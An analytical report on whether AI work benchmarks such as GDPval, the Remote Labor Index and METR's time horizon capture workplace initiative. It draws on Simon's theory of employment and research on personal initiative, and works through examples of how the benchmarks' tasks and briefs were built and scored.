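# Do GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and METR's time horizon measure initiative at work?

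## What initiative at work consists of

Since 2025, several research groups have tried to measure how well AI systems do work that people are normally paid to do. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and the time horizon are three of their measures.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) had experienced professionals from 44 occupations turn their own work into tasks, each with a request and a deliverable, which is the file or other product a worker hands over. Other professionals from the same occupation then compare an AI's deliverable with the human expert's, without labels showing which is which. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects, mostly from online freelancers, and gave them to AI agents, which are AI models that work in a loop with tools and so can take many steps towards a goal. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable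 client would accept the agent's deliverable as the commissioned work. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task at which an AI agent is expected to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. METR estimates the time horizon from more than a hundred tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

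All three measures test how well an AI answers requests, not how well it does a job. Before the AI starts, somebody else has noticed that the work needs doing, decided that it is worth the money and written down what the result should look like. Patwardhan and colleagues call GDPval's tasks "precisely-specified and one-shot" and acknowledge that in real life it often takes effort to understand what to work on. METR warns that most jobs do not consist of well-specified tasks, meaning tasks whose goal, inputs and standard of success are clear from the start.

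Initiative is the everyday word for what seems to be missing. It means starting useful work, or changing its direction, without being told to, in service of a purpose that somebody has given the worker. The word covers several abilities, and a test can require one of them while ruling out another.

### Questions, commissions and roles

A lot of paid work resembles neither a system answering queries nor a worker doing a job, though the charge sounds as if these were the only two possibilities.

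Someone who asks how many customers cancelled in March wants a fact, and the exchange ends when they get it. Someone who commissions a piece of work wants a product and describes it in a brief, a written statement of what to produce and what requirements it must meet. The worker decides how to produce it. A role is a continuing responsibility for an area of work, and nobody lists its tasks in advance. An accountant who answers a question about sales tax, one who prepares a set of books for a fee and a company's finance manager may all have the same training, but only the finance manager has to work out each week what needs to be done.

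Commissions already require planning, often a lot of it. Projects in the Remote Labor Index took freelancers 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5, and a few took more than 100. GDPval's tasks took experts about seven hours on average. No client writes down 29 hours of steps, so the worker has to decide what to do first, which tools to use, and when an early choice has turned out badly enough to go back and change it. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Most of the tasks in these measures are commissions, so it is wrong to describe the measures as tests of answering queries.

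Carrying out a commission is still very different from holding a role. METR says its two-hour tasks are best understood as tasks that a new hire or freelance contractor with little or no context could finish in two hours. Context here means what a worker knows about the project, the organisation and its people beyond what the brief contains. People who hold a role build up context over months and use it to decide what to do next.

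### Simon's theory of employment

*A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) distinguishes a sales contract from an employment contract and models when rational parties would prefer the second. In a sales contract, the buyer and seller settle the product and the price at the same time. In an employment contract, the worker accepts a wage and agrees to let the employer decide later what the work will be. *Authority inside the firm* (Baudry and Tinel, 2004) quotes Simon's definition of the authority this creates, which is that an employer has authority over a worker when the worker lets the employer choose among the things the worker might do in the job.

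The permission has limits, and Simon used the model to work out what limits the parties would rationally set. A company that hires an analyst can ask for a forecast one week and a survey the next, but it cannot ask the analyst to repaint the office. Later economists call the range within these limits an "acceptance zone". Baudry and Tinel say employees obey willingly inside the zone as long as the employer pays fairly and does not try to expand it.

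A small example shows why an employer would pay for the right to choose later. Suppose a firm will need either its database or its website repaired next month, with equal chances, and that the repair it turns out to need is worth 10 to it and the other one 2. If it has to order a repair today, it can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, whichever it picks. If it can wait and see, it gets 10 every time. In general, where V(x) is the uncertain value of task x,

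E[max V(x)] ≥ max E[V(x)],

and the two sides are equal only if a single task is best whatever happens. The difference, 4 in the example, is the most the firm should pay for the right to decide later. Chaserant (2010), in *L’autorité ne fait pas le contrat de travail*, interprets Simon's contract in just this way, as an ordinary purchase of labour plus a call option on the employee's tasks, a call option being a right to demand something later on terms agreed now. Chaserant's complaint is that this is not what lawyers mean by employment. That may well be so, but the economic distinction is enough for separating a role from a commission.

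A more serious objection is that flexibility may not be special to employment. Raith (2023), in *Employee or Contractor?*, points out that an independent IT specialist will also work on the database instead of the website if the client currently needs that, though each change requires a new deal. In Raith's model, the difference is that a contractor can decline or ask for more money, while an employee has promised to be available at an agreed wage. This holds even for a job with only one task.

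Raith's argument implies that role-holders aren't the only people who are useful in a changing business, since a firm could adapt well by placing one commission after another. But somebody at the firm would have to keep noticing what to order next, which is the part of the job that the commissions leave out.

Simon's model also leaves the noticing to the employer. An employee who waited for the boss to select x, and then did x well, would be an ideal employee by Simon's definition but would show no initiative. Economists have since loosened this assumption. In Raith's model, the employer can delegate the choice of tasks to an employee, who still owes the firm a service. Delegation is efficient when the tasks differ more in the burden they place on the worker than in the benefit they bring the firm, though even then the employer may make more profit by keeping the choice. Baudry and Tinel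 report two other approaches. Oliver Hart and John Moore assume an employee who figures out what the employer would want and does it. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole find that delegation encourages a subordinate's initiative, but by initiative they mainly mean effort, such as gathering information. Forty years after his first paper, Simon (1991) was still asking why most people are employees rather than contractors, and why they put initiative into the decisions that employers leave to them.

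These theories are about who has the right to choose and what that right is worth. They contain very little about what a person does all day when left to choose, which work psychologists have studied directly.

### Personal initiative in work psychology

*Personal Initiative* (Frese and Fay, 2001) defines personal initiative as work behaviour that is self-starting, proactive and persistent. Self-starting means that the person acts without being told to and without the role explicitly requiring it. Proactive means that the person anticipates problems and opportunities before having to respond to them. Persistence is necessary because changes rarely work the first time and other people often dislike them. One of the paper's examples is a university secretary whose formal task is to book her boss's travel through an approved agency. She finds the discount poor, rings other agencies and negotiates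 a better one. She does this without being asked, because she knows there will be more trips to book.

The research began after German unification, when western managers who had taken over operations in the east complained that their new employees lacked initiative. Frese and colleagues found that initiative was lower in the east, partly because jobs there were less complex and gave people less control over their work. So a worker's record under detailed instructions is weak evidence of how the same worker would behave with more freedom. Similarly, a test that supplies a complete brief cannot show whether an AI has initiative.

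Frese and Fay argue that a worker who follows a detailed prescription for a task is not self-starting, and that less clear prescriptions leave more room for self-starting. They also say that initiative often concerns a subproblem of an assigned task, as when an assembly worker realises that drilling a hole too deep could damage the cables underneath and warns the others. They judge how far an action is self-started by its "psychological distance" from the normal or obvious course, so an executive who adopts a reform that every trade magazine is already recommending does not count as self-starting. This test is stricter than the meaning of initiative used here, which also covers someone who looks for problems, as expected, because that is their role.

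They also break initiative into stages of action: setting a goal, collecting information, making and carrying out a plan, and monitoring the results. Their running example is an employee of a small company where people have complained about the website at five meetings. She decides to fix it herself, studies other companies' sites, makes a plan that fits the budget and a fallback in case her colleagues reject it, and adds a daily visitor count to see if the new site starts to lose its appeal.

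*Making things happen* (Parker, Bindl and Strauss, 2010) reduces the stages to two: generating a proactive goal and striving to achieve it. Bindl's doctoral thesis of the same title (2010) has four: envisioning, planning, enacting and learning from the outcome. The distinction between generating a goal and striving for it is the most useful one for judging AI benchmarks, because a benchmark that supplies the goal can test only the striving. A system's performance on such a benchmark may not predict whether it would have found a sensible goal by itself.

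Measuring any of this in people is laborious. Frese and Fay used an interview in which they asked, for example, whether the respondent had looked into a problem at work and suggested a solution in the past two years. If so, the interviewer probed further to find out whether this had been part of the job or an assignment. To measure persistence, the interviewer described a difficulty, such as a colleague whose shoddy work keeps making extra work for the respondent. The interviewer insisted that each remedy the respondent proposed would not help and asked for another, then counted how many obstacles the respondent got past. Interviewers also rated whether respondents dealt with the problem themselves or passed it to someone else, usually a supervisor.

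The psychologists chose not to ask supervisors for ratings, since bosses often find people with a lot of initiative tiring or even rebellious. Ratings by respondents' spouses correlated with the interview scores. A personality questionnaire did much less well. Its correlations with the interview measures ranged from 0.11 to 0.29, and in one long-running study the interview measure of initiative predicted whether people who lost their jobs found new ones, but the questionnaire did not. The interview also has weaknesses. It depends on memory and hypothetical situations, and it does not cover every stage of action. But by probing, interviewers can learn whose idea the work was, which they would miss if they inspected only the finished work.

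### Five parts of initiative

Put together, the economics and the psychology suggest five parts that a test of AI could include or leave out separately.

1. Choosing what to work on. This is the selection of x in Simon's model, moved to the worker's side, and it includes deciding that something is not worth doing.
2. Turning an unclear request into a definite task. Frese and Fay call the human version redefinition: people translate what the organisation asks for into goals they can act on, and the result may differ from what the boss had in mind.
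3. Planning the steps, and changing the plan when it stops working.
4. Consulting other people, whether to get information, to settle what they want or to win their agreement.
5. Follow-through, which means carrying the work to its result over time by checking it, responding to feedback, fixing problems and judging when it is finished.

Frese and Fay do not treat consulting people as a separate stage. In their account, it is part of searching for information, seeking feedback and persuading reluctant colleagues. This report treats it separately because a test can leave it out entirely and keep everything else. GDPval, for example, excludes communication between individuals from its scope.

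None of the five requires a worker to invent a final purpose of their own. The employee who rebuilt the website set herself a goal that nobody had assigned, but she did it to increase sales, which the company already wanted. Frese and Fay list "pro-company" among the features of personal initiative. So an AI with no ambitions of its own could still show initiative, though it would need a purpose from someone and enough judgement to see what that purpose requires on a given day.

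### An analyst at a subscription firm

An analyst at a firm that sells a monthly subscription could end up working on the loss of customers in any of three ways.

In the first, the head of sales sends a full brief for a report on customer losses in the third quarter, based on two attached files of cancellations and payments. The brief defines a lost customer as one who has not paid for 30 days. The head of sales wants the figures by plan, country and month of sign-up, in five pages and a spreadsheet, by Friday. The analyst still has to plan how to clean the files and match the records, and work out which calculations depend on others. The task also involves some follow-through, because a careful analyst checks that the totals in the report agree with those in the files. But the subject is fixed, the terms are clear, and the analyst doesn't need to talk to anyone. The analyst could show initiative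 on a subproblem, for example by mentioning, without being asked, that the firm has been charging some customers twice.

In the second case the head of sales stops by and says, "Customer losses look odd, look into it." This might refer to a jump last month, a figure that disagrees with the finance department's, or a country where nobody seems to cancel, so the analyst should ask. Suppose the answer is that losses doubled in August. The analyst finds that most of the extra cancellations happened on two days, asks the billing team what happened then, and learns that the firm had switched to a new payment company, whose system rejected thousands of valid cards. Most of these customers never meant to leave. The task has now changed to separating the failed payments from the real departures and correcting the figures. After the corrected figures go out, somebody still has to check in September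 that the cards are going through. The head of sales chose the subject, and the analyst did nearly everything else, including choosing which leads to follow.

In the third case nobody asks for anything. The analyst's role is to help the firm understand and keep its customers, and the analyst notices that people who joined at a discount tend to leave in their fourth month, when the price goes up. The analyst has to decide whether to spend a week on this or on other work, such as an overdue forecast and a sales dashboard that half the company complains about. The right decision may be to write it down and leave it for later. If the analyst goes ahead, the next step is to turn the hunch into something that data could confirm or refute. It makes sense to ask the marketing team early, because they may already know about the pattern and accept it for the sake of growth. The analyst also has no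 authority to change prices. Others accept an employee's initiative only within a certain zone, just as employees accept an employer's orders only within one. A good part of the work at this level consists of bringing a proposal to whoever can decide, then finding out some months later whether the change helped.

| Part of initiative | Full brief | "Look into it" | No request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to work on | No | Only within the subject | Yes |
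| Turning an unclear request into a definite task | No | Yes | Yes, starting from a hunch |
| Planning the steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consulting other people | No | Yes | Yes |
| Follow-through | Up to the handover | Until the fault is fixed | Until the result is known |

All three routes could end in the same five-page report, and an expert who compared the reports without knowing their history couldn't tell which analyst had received a full brief and which had received nothing. The length of a task also doesn't show how much the worker had to decide about what was worth doing. The report with the full brief might take a week because the files are a mess, while the analyst who acted unasked might need only an hour to find the pattern in the fourth month. METR cautions that a time horizon expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a person needs for it, and not how long an AI can act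 autonomously.

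## How GDPval turns an occupation into tasks

GDPval's tasks resemble the analyst's report on third-quarter losses, for which the head of sales sent a full brief. But OpenAI started from whole occupations, and in many of them people spend a good part of the day deciding what to do next. That part of the job dropped out in stages as OpenAI chose the occupations, had experts write the tasks, and set the grading rules.

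### Occupations as lists of tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, from real estate (13.8%) down to information (5.4%). Within each sector, they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. The list includes only four from retail, so it has 44 occupations. People in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. General and operations managers are the largest group by total pay, followed by registered nurses and software developers. The list also includes lawyers, concierges and supervisors of police detectives.

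GDPval used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, to decide which occupations were digital. O*NET describes an occupation largely as a list of tasks, such as "Identify security system weaknesses, using penetration tests", with ratings of each task's relevance, importance and frequency. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled every task as digital or non-digital. GDPval put the three ratings on a common scale and averaged them to give each task a weight. An occupation qualified if its digital tasks carried at least 60% of the total weight. O*NET has no ratings for some occupations, including software developers and project management specialists, so for those GDPval counted tasks instead of weighting them.

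Up to 40% of the weighted work in a qualifying occupation can therefore be physical, and GDPval leaves all of it out. This narrows the benchmark but has little to do with initiative. O*NET's format matters more. It lists the tasks security engineers do (in Simon's terms, the possible values of x), but not how an engineer chooses among them, such as by deciding that the payments system needs a penetration test this month and the staff directory can wait.

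O*NET also covers broader "work activities", such as thinking creatively. The 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, out of 1,320, touch 26 of the 41 work activities but only 208 of 1,470 specific O*NET tasks. The low coverage of specific tasks is not surprising with so few tasks published. But even complete coverage would not test whether an AI can choose what to do, because it can carry out an activity in a test without having to decide when that activity is worthwhile.

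The researchers also checked their digital label against a scheme by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, which scores occupations on five kinds of content. More digital occupations tended to score higher on non-routine cognitive work, which includes both analytical and interpersonal work. So the 60% rule favours jobs that involve a lot of contact with colleagues and clients, but OpenAI then left communication between individuals out of the tasks.

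### Writing and reviewing the request

OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. About one in ten applicants passed the screening, and those who did had to complete a practice task to a reviewer's satisfaction before writing real ones. In the later version of their paper, Patwardhan and colleagues explain that the experts based tasks on work they had done themselves and then matched those tasks to O*NET. The choice of tasks therefore depended on what work the experts remembered, and O*NET served as a check on how well the tasks covered each occupation.

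About two thirds of the requests come with at least one reference file. By the time a request exists, the contributor who wrote it has chosen what to work on, turned it into a definite task and usually collected the material. The contributor has also skipped work that did not fit the format, such as a morning of phone calls that ended in a decision to do nothing. OpenAI told contributors to leave out personal and confidential information, and they replaced anything that slipped through with realistic fictional data. That was sensible, but it removed some of the company history that a person in the job would use.

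Experts in the same occupation may disagree about what work is typical of it. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gives the example of recreation workers. A camp director might think of equipment rentals, while someone at a city community centre spends far more time on scheduling and paperwork. GDPval averages out some of this disagreement by using 30 tasks and at least five experts per occupation. Transformer also points out that self-contained projects can't capture what happens between tasks, including meetings and gradually earning a client's trust.

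OpenAI's models then screened every task for missing files and work that looked too simple. Each task next went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. A generalist checked it against the project's rules. A reviewer from the same occupation judged whether it was representative and confirmed that someone else in the occupation could complete it with the context provided. Another expert then worked with the writer until the task met the standard.

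Reviewers checking for context would have rejected a task like "Customer losses look odd, look into it", because no other analyst could do it without going back to the head of sales. OpenAI had a good reason for this check, since a grader can't fairly compare two answers if the people who wrote them understood the request differently. But it means that the task's author has nearly always turned an unclear request into a definite task before the AI starts, just as they have already chosen what to work on.

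However, experts rated 89% of the published tasks as well-specified, meaning that the instructions had roughly the clarity and detail they would expect in real work. They rated 8% as underspecified and about 3% as overspecified. So GDPval's requests probably do resemble real commissions, but the ratings don't measure how much of the experts' own work arrives as a commission.

### A procedure for a golf club

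Patwardhan and colleagues print one of the public prompts in full on a conference poster. In it, the AI plays a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club's secondary membership, called the hale club, lets new or prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a home there, and the concierges manage the bookings. The AI must write a standard operating procedure, a document that sets out the steps staff follow to make these bookings. One attached file contains the steps, and another contains the screenshots. The finished document must be a professionally branded PDF that is easy to follow in print and on a screen. The concierge team will use it as their official reference for entering bookings accurately and consistently.

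The AI still has to match the screenshots to the steps, arrange the pages so that a new concierge can follow them, and check that nothing is missing, which takes planning and some follow-through. If a screenshot contradicted a written step, the AI could point that out without being asked, which would be the kind of initiative on a subproblem that Frese and Fay describe.

The AI only has to write and lay out the procedure. In a real club, somebody would have shown much more initiative before this prompt was written. They would probably have noticed that concierges were entering bookings in different ways, and decided that a written procedure was a better remedy than half an hour of training or a change to the booking software. They would have found out the correct steps, perhaps from the colleague who makes the fewest mistakes, and taken the screenshots. A few weeks after the PDF went round,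 somebody would have to check the bookings again to see whether the mistakes had stopped.

Some task writers specify even more. In one task for auditors that Patwardhan and colleagues released, the AI tests the accuracy of a bank's figures on financial crime risk. It has to calculate a sample size, mark the selected rows in column K and put the results in a new spreadsheet called "Sample", with the calculation on the second tab. The scoring guide gives points for the exact names of the file and the worksheets, but also for making very large changes in the figures easy to spot. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* reproduces a task about a band's stage plot, a diagram of where the musicians and equipment go. The task's writer even says that the AI need not think about extra microphones, because the sound crew at each venue will deal with them.

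### What graders can reward

Graders see the request and its reference files, then rank the unlabelled deliverables by how well they fulfil the request. One comparison takes more than an hour on average. For the 2025 results, each model attempted each of the 220 public tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt. Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. Graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from an AI, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

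Holistic judgement by experts suits this kind of work because no automatic test can measure whether a procedure is pleasant to use. But graders judge the work against the request. An AI that sent a memo arguing that the golf club needed better booking software, instead of doing the requested work, would lose the comparison even if it was right. Graders can reward an AI for a useful warning that nobody asked for, but the task authors did not have to include anything worth warning about.

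The human competitor has an advantage too. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), graders compare the AI's deliverable with the one produced by the task's writer. The AI is new to the request, while the writer knows what every sentence of it was supposed to mean and usually remembers the real case behind it. If anything, this makes the AI's win rate, the share of comparisons in which graders prefer its deliverable, lower than it would be against a worker who was also new to the request.

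GDPval does test follow-through up to the moment of handover, as one experiment in the paper shows. GPT-5 often submitted files with obvious faults, such as black squares in more than half of its PDFs. Patwardhan and colleagues then added general instructions to turn each document into images, look at every page and fix whatever was wrong. The share of agents that inspected their work rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares disappeared and the win rate rose by five percentage points, though 64% of PowerPoint files still had egregious formatting errors, down from 86%. GPT-5 had been able to look at its own pages all along but mostly did so only when told to, which shows little initiative.

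GDPval tests nothing after the handover, because no client comes back with comments. OpenAI gives two examples of what this leaves out: revising a legal brief after a client's feedback and reworking a data analysis after spotting an anomaly. An agent can do some of the reworking within its single attempt if it notices the anomaly, but it cannot respond to client feedback at all. Patwardhan and colleagues add that the tasks exclude proprietary software and extensive tacit knowledge, meaning what people know from experience and rarely write down.

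In another of OpenAI's examples, a lawyer may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right way to help. OpenAI also acknowledges that most jobs are "more than just a collection of tasks that can be written down". Critics who say that GDPval leaves out much of what initiative involves are repeating a caveat that OpenAI published with the results. A win rate does not measure the share of a job that an AI could take over.

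### The experiment with shortened prompts

Patwardhan and colleagues ran one experiment to measure the effect of less clear requests. They rewrote the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They cut directions to particular data in the reference files, advice on how to approach the problem and detailed formatting requirements. Human experts then graded GPT-5's work from the short prompts. The model did worse than it had with the full prompts, and the researchers report that it struggled most to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the public tasks, so its scores are not comparable with the main results.

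A short version of the golf club prompt might ask for a booking procedure based on the two attached files, without specifying the branding or print format or explaining what each file contains. The AI would have to infer these details from the situation, which is part of turning an unclear request into a definite task. The experiment therefore tests one of the five parts of initiative.

The GDPval paper overstates what the short prompt tests when it says the prompt also tests whether a model can work out what to work on. Even the short prompt asks for a particular product, and the attached files make the subject obvious. The AI never has to weigh writing the procedure against doing some other job, or ask whether the club needs a procedure.

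GPT-5 also had nobody to ask about what the short prompts left out. A concierge who wasn't sure whether the manager wanted a PDF or a poster would ask. GPT-5 could only guess, and a reasonable guess may still lose to the work of an expert who knew the answer. GDPval reports no trial in which professionals worked from the same short prompts, so some of the fall in GPT-5's performance may be a loss that any newcomer would have suffered. The experiment also combines the effects of cutting quite different details from the prompts. Failing to find the right column in a spreadsheet is a worse sign than choosing a layout that the client happened not to want.

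The detail in the full prompts helped GPT-5, so part of its score in the main results depended on the work of the people who wrote those prompts. In a workplace, somebody would have to spend time writing that detail.

### What a brief may cost

Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how much time a professional could save with AI, but they don't count the time it takes to write the brief. In their basic scenario, the professional gives the task to the AI once, reviews the deliverable and does the whole task personally if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

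T = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the time the model takes, R is the time for review, H is the time an expert needs to do the task and w is the win rate. Here w counts only the deliverables that graders preferred to the human's, so a tie counts as a failure. For GPT-5, H is 404 minutes, R is 109 minutes and w is 39%. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the experts, which makes M about 4.5 minutes. So

T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

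a saving of 44 minutes, or 11%. The model's speed hardly affects the result. The professional spends 109 minutes on review every time and, in 61% of cases, then has to do the job anyway.

Now let B be the extra minutes that somebody spends writing a brief for the AI, beyond any explanation the work would have needed without it. The total becomes T + B, and the saving is gone once

B > wH − R − M = 0.39 × 404 − 109 − 4.5 ≈ 44 minutes.

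This last step is not in the paper, but the same sum works for the other OpenAI models whose figures Patwardhan and colleagues give.

| Model | Win rate | Expected time with AI | Extra brief-writing time that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 minutes | None: already 60 minutes slower than working alone |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 398 minutes | 6 minutes |
| o3 | 35.2% | 373 minutes | 31 minutes |
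| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 minutes | 44 minutes |

Forty-four minutes is a short time to explain a job that takes nearly seven hours, and whoever prepared the steps and screenshots for the golf club may well have needed more. But when a client has already sent a complete brief, B is close to zero. A manager who delegates to a colleague also has to explain the job, so only the difference in explaining time counts. That difference will be largest where the colleague has worked on the project for months and needs only a sentence of explanation.

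The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. The formula is harsh because it treats every deliverable that fails to beat the expert's as worthless. When other experts re-examined the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". If the professional used everything except the bad and catastrophic ones, only about 18% of tasks would need redoing, and the professional could spend more than three and a half hours on the brief before losing the saving. The threshold also depends on the estimate of H. Elsewhere in the paper, the average time for the same 220 tasks is 9.49 hours, which would raise the threshold from 44 minutes to about 109.

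Patwardhan and colleagues also consider a professional who keeps asking the AI for new attempts until one is good enough. The expected time is then (M + R)/w, or about 291 minutes for GPT-5, which leaves 113 minutes for the brief. This assumes that a model is as likely to succeed at a task after failing it as before, but I expect it would fail some tasks every time.

The formula leaves out the cost of disasters, which makes the AI look better. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's losing deliverables were "catastrophic", for work such as a wrong diagnosis. The formula also leaves out the time supervisors spend reviewing human work, which makes the AI look worse. The professional could save time by writing a shorter brief, but the experiment with shortened prompts suggests that w would then fall.

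### Scores and successors since 2025

In the original 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated as good as or better than the expert's. Models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. When experts preferred the human's work, the most common reason was that the AI had not fully followed the instructions, for example by leaving out required content. These failures would have made a lack of initiative hard to see.

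Those scores are out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) reports wins or ties in 84.9% of comparisons for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. If we count ties as successes, set w to 84.9% and leave the other times unchanged, writing the brief could take nearly four hours before it cancelled the saving. The time spent on briefs, a strong objection to relying on GPT-5, is now a much weaker one. Even with a higher win rate, somebody still has to notice that the work needs doing before they can write the brief.

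The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs an independent version, GDPval-AA, that includes newer models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, an agent attempts each of 220 tasks once and produces files, and a panel of judges compares deliverables in pairs. Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, with the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600. In autumn 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866. Under the usual Elo formula, the judges would prefer its work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time.

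The judges are AI models, so these ratings are weaker evidence than human experts' ratings. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, slightly less often than the experts agreed with each other, and it did worse when grading strong OpenAI models.

According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a redesign of GDPval-AA replaced its single AI judge with three, updated the software available to agents and raised the limit on each task from 100 turns to 250. A turn is one round of the agent's loop, in which it might run a program or open a file. The higher limit allows longer plans and more checking, but the agent still has no client to question. The old limit also seems to have been enough for the leading models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 used 60.

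OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it planned versions of GDPval with more interactivity and ambiguity. As of December 2026, it does not seem to have released one. Models taking GDPval still receive the whole brief at the start and cannot consult anyone while they work.

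## How the Remote Labor Index selects and scores freelance projects

The non-profit Center for AI Safety developed the Remote Labor Index with the data company Scale AI, using whole projects, most of which a client had already paid for. OpenAI instead built GDPval by dividing occupations into tasks. Mazeika and colleagues considered sorting their projects by O*NET as well, but O*NET describes the broad, continuing responsibilities of long-term workers, so they used the job categories of Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. In Simon's terms, the index samples sales contracts and excludes employment contracts.

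### Buying finished work

Upwork sorts its jobs into 64 categories, from bookkeeping to video animation. The researchers ruled out about 20 of them, advertised a job in each of the others and asked the freelancers they hired for samples of past work. They recruited 358 people, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours through the site, and bought 550 projects at an average of $41 each. After several rounds of review, the Remote Labor Index had 240 projects from 23 categories. Most of the projects come from these freelancers, and most of the rest are digital work that the researchers found online and got permission to use.

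Each project consists of a brief, a folder of input files and the professional's own deliverable. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours, while the averages were about $633 and 28.9 hours. The averages are higher because a few projects were very large. The longest took 450 hours and the most expensive cost $22,500. The professionals reported these figures themselves and often rounded them. The researchers also looked at 275 jobs by 60 randomly chosen Upwork freelancers and found a similar average length, so the projects are not unusually small for freelance work.

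The briefs came from the freelancers, not directly from their clients. Mazeika and colleagues kept the clients' wording where they could, but asked the freelancers for clarifications and missing materials. They accepted a project only if an agent could complete it without outside information. They then arranged every brief under three headings: the work, the materials provided and the deliverables expected. A freelancer who has finished a job knows what the client explained along the way, so the brief may now include answers that the freelancer originally got by talking to the client. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

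The Remote Labor Index also includes only projects that ended with work good enough for a client to accept. This excludes cases such as a designer talking a client out of an unnecessary new logo, which may show excellent judgement but leaves the designer with no deliverable to sell.

### What the market had settled and what the rules removed

A client on Upwork normally decides what to buy before looking for someone to make it. A tree-care company that orders a 60-second advertisement, as in one of the Remote Labor Index's projects, has already decided that it needs the advertisement more than, say, a second van. The project enters the benchmark with that decision already made.

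But much freelance work doesn't fit this pattern, so the researchers wrote rules to exclude it. A category was eligible only if most of its jobs were projects with an end, not open-ended contractor roles. One freelancer had to be able to do the work alone, and the work could not inherently require contact with the client, as tutoring does. Evaluators had to be able to judge the result immediately, which ruled out search engine optimisation (moving a website up in search results) because its effects take time to appear.

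The Remote Labor Index excludes open-ended roles, the freelance work that most resembles a job. A contractor who looks after a shop's website month after month has to notice problems, such as a checkout page that is slow on phones, and decide whether they matter more than the spring sale. The index also excludes projects whose results take time to appear, which removes the last stage of follow-through. For example, a search specialist who rewrites a page in March checks its rankings in April and tries something else if they haven't moved.

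Another rule excluded work on clients' live services, such as testing their websites for faults. Testers look for problems that nobody has described yet, so they have to choose where to look. Quality assurance testing is one of 18 categories that the researchers excluded entirely, along with project management, product management and recruiting. They also excluded content writing, for a reason unrelated to initiative. AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would have added little information. Leaving them out probably makes scores on the index lower than they would be on a representative sample of online freelance work.

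The Remote Labor Index excludes work that is impossible without the client, but it can include projects where the freelancer and the client talked every day. In one project, the client wants five short animations of new earbuds. The original animator may well have sent a rough version and asked whether the case should open more slowly. An AI gets the brief and the photographs but can't ask the client questions.

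| Part of initiative | What the client had usually settled | What the benchmark removed | What is left for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to work on | The project | Continuing roles | Choices within the project |
| Turning an unclear request into a definite task | Much of it, in the job description | Gaps that freelancers could fill afterwards | Mostly questions of taste and design |
| Planning the steps | Very little | Nothing | Nearly everything |
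| Consulting other people | Nothing | Questions, teamwork and clients' comments | Nothing |
| Follow-through | Usually ends when the client accepts the work | Revisions after comments, and slow results | Checking and fixing before the handover |

The Remote Labor Index leaves almost all of the planning to the agent. To make the earbuds videos, an agent has to build a 3D model from a few photographs, decide what each clip should show, animate it and export the files in the right format. The brief lists four features to show but doesn't explain how to do any of this.

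### The instruction to ask no questions

In the 2025 evaluation, the instructions told agents to create "only the deliverables described" and included the line "Do not ask any questions." The ban on questions is reasonable in a test that runs unattended, because an agent that waited for a reply would hand over nothing. But the index therefore cannot measure whether an AI knows when to ask. An agent that notices an ambiguity and guesses may produce the same files as one that never noticed it.

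How much this matters depends on what the briefs leave open. One client wants three designs for a bathroom and six furniture layouts for the rest of the apartment. The brief specifies where the toilet goes, how large the images must be and which drawings need feet and inches. But the designer has to choose the final layout from the six and draw its lighting, electrical and floor plans. In an ordinary commission, the client would probably want to make that choice, perhaps after mentioning that the apartment needs room for a piano or a second child. The AI has to choose without knowing about such needs, though an evaluator who doesn't know about them either will presumably accept any sensible layout.

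In another project, a client wants an interactive dashboard about happiness in different countries. It must have a map linked to a second chart, and the design should fit the theme of happiness. The client suggests stacked bars or a spider chart for the second chart. A freelancer could send the client a sketch to find out what design they have in mind. An AI must work that out alone, so the index does include some of the work of making a vague request specific, but most of the open questions in these examples have many good answers.

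Agents that ran in OpenHands, a command-line environment, also had to put only the requested files in the output folder. The instructions gave README files, which usually contain explanatory notes, as an example of what to leave out. Suppose an agent noticed that two measurements of the veranda contradicted each other. A freelancer would mention this in the message sent with the plans, which would be initiative on a subproblem in Frese and Fay's sense. The agent could correct the drawing, but it could not add a separate note to the files that evaluators open.

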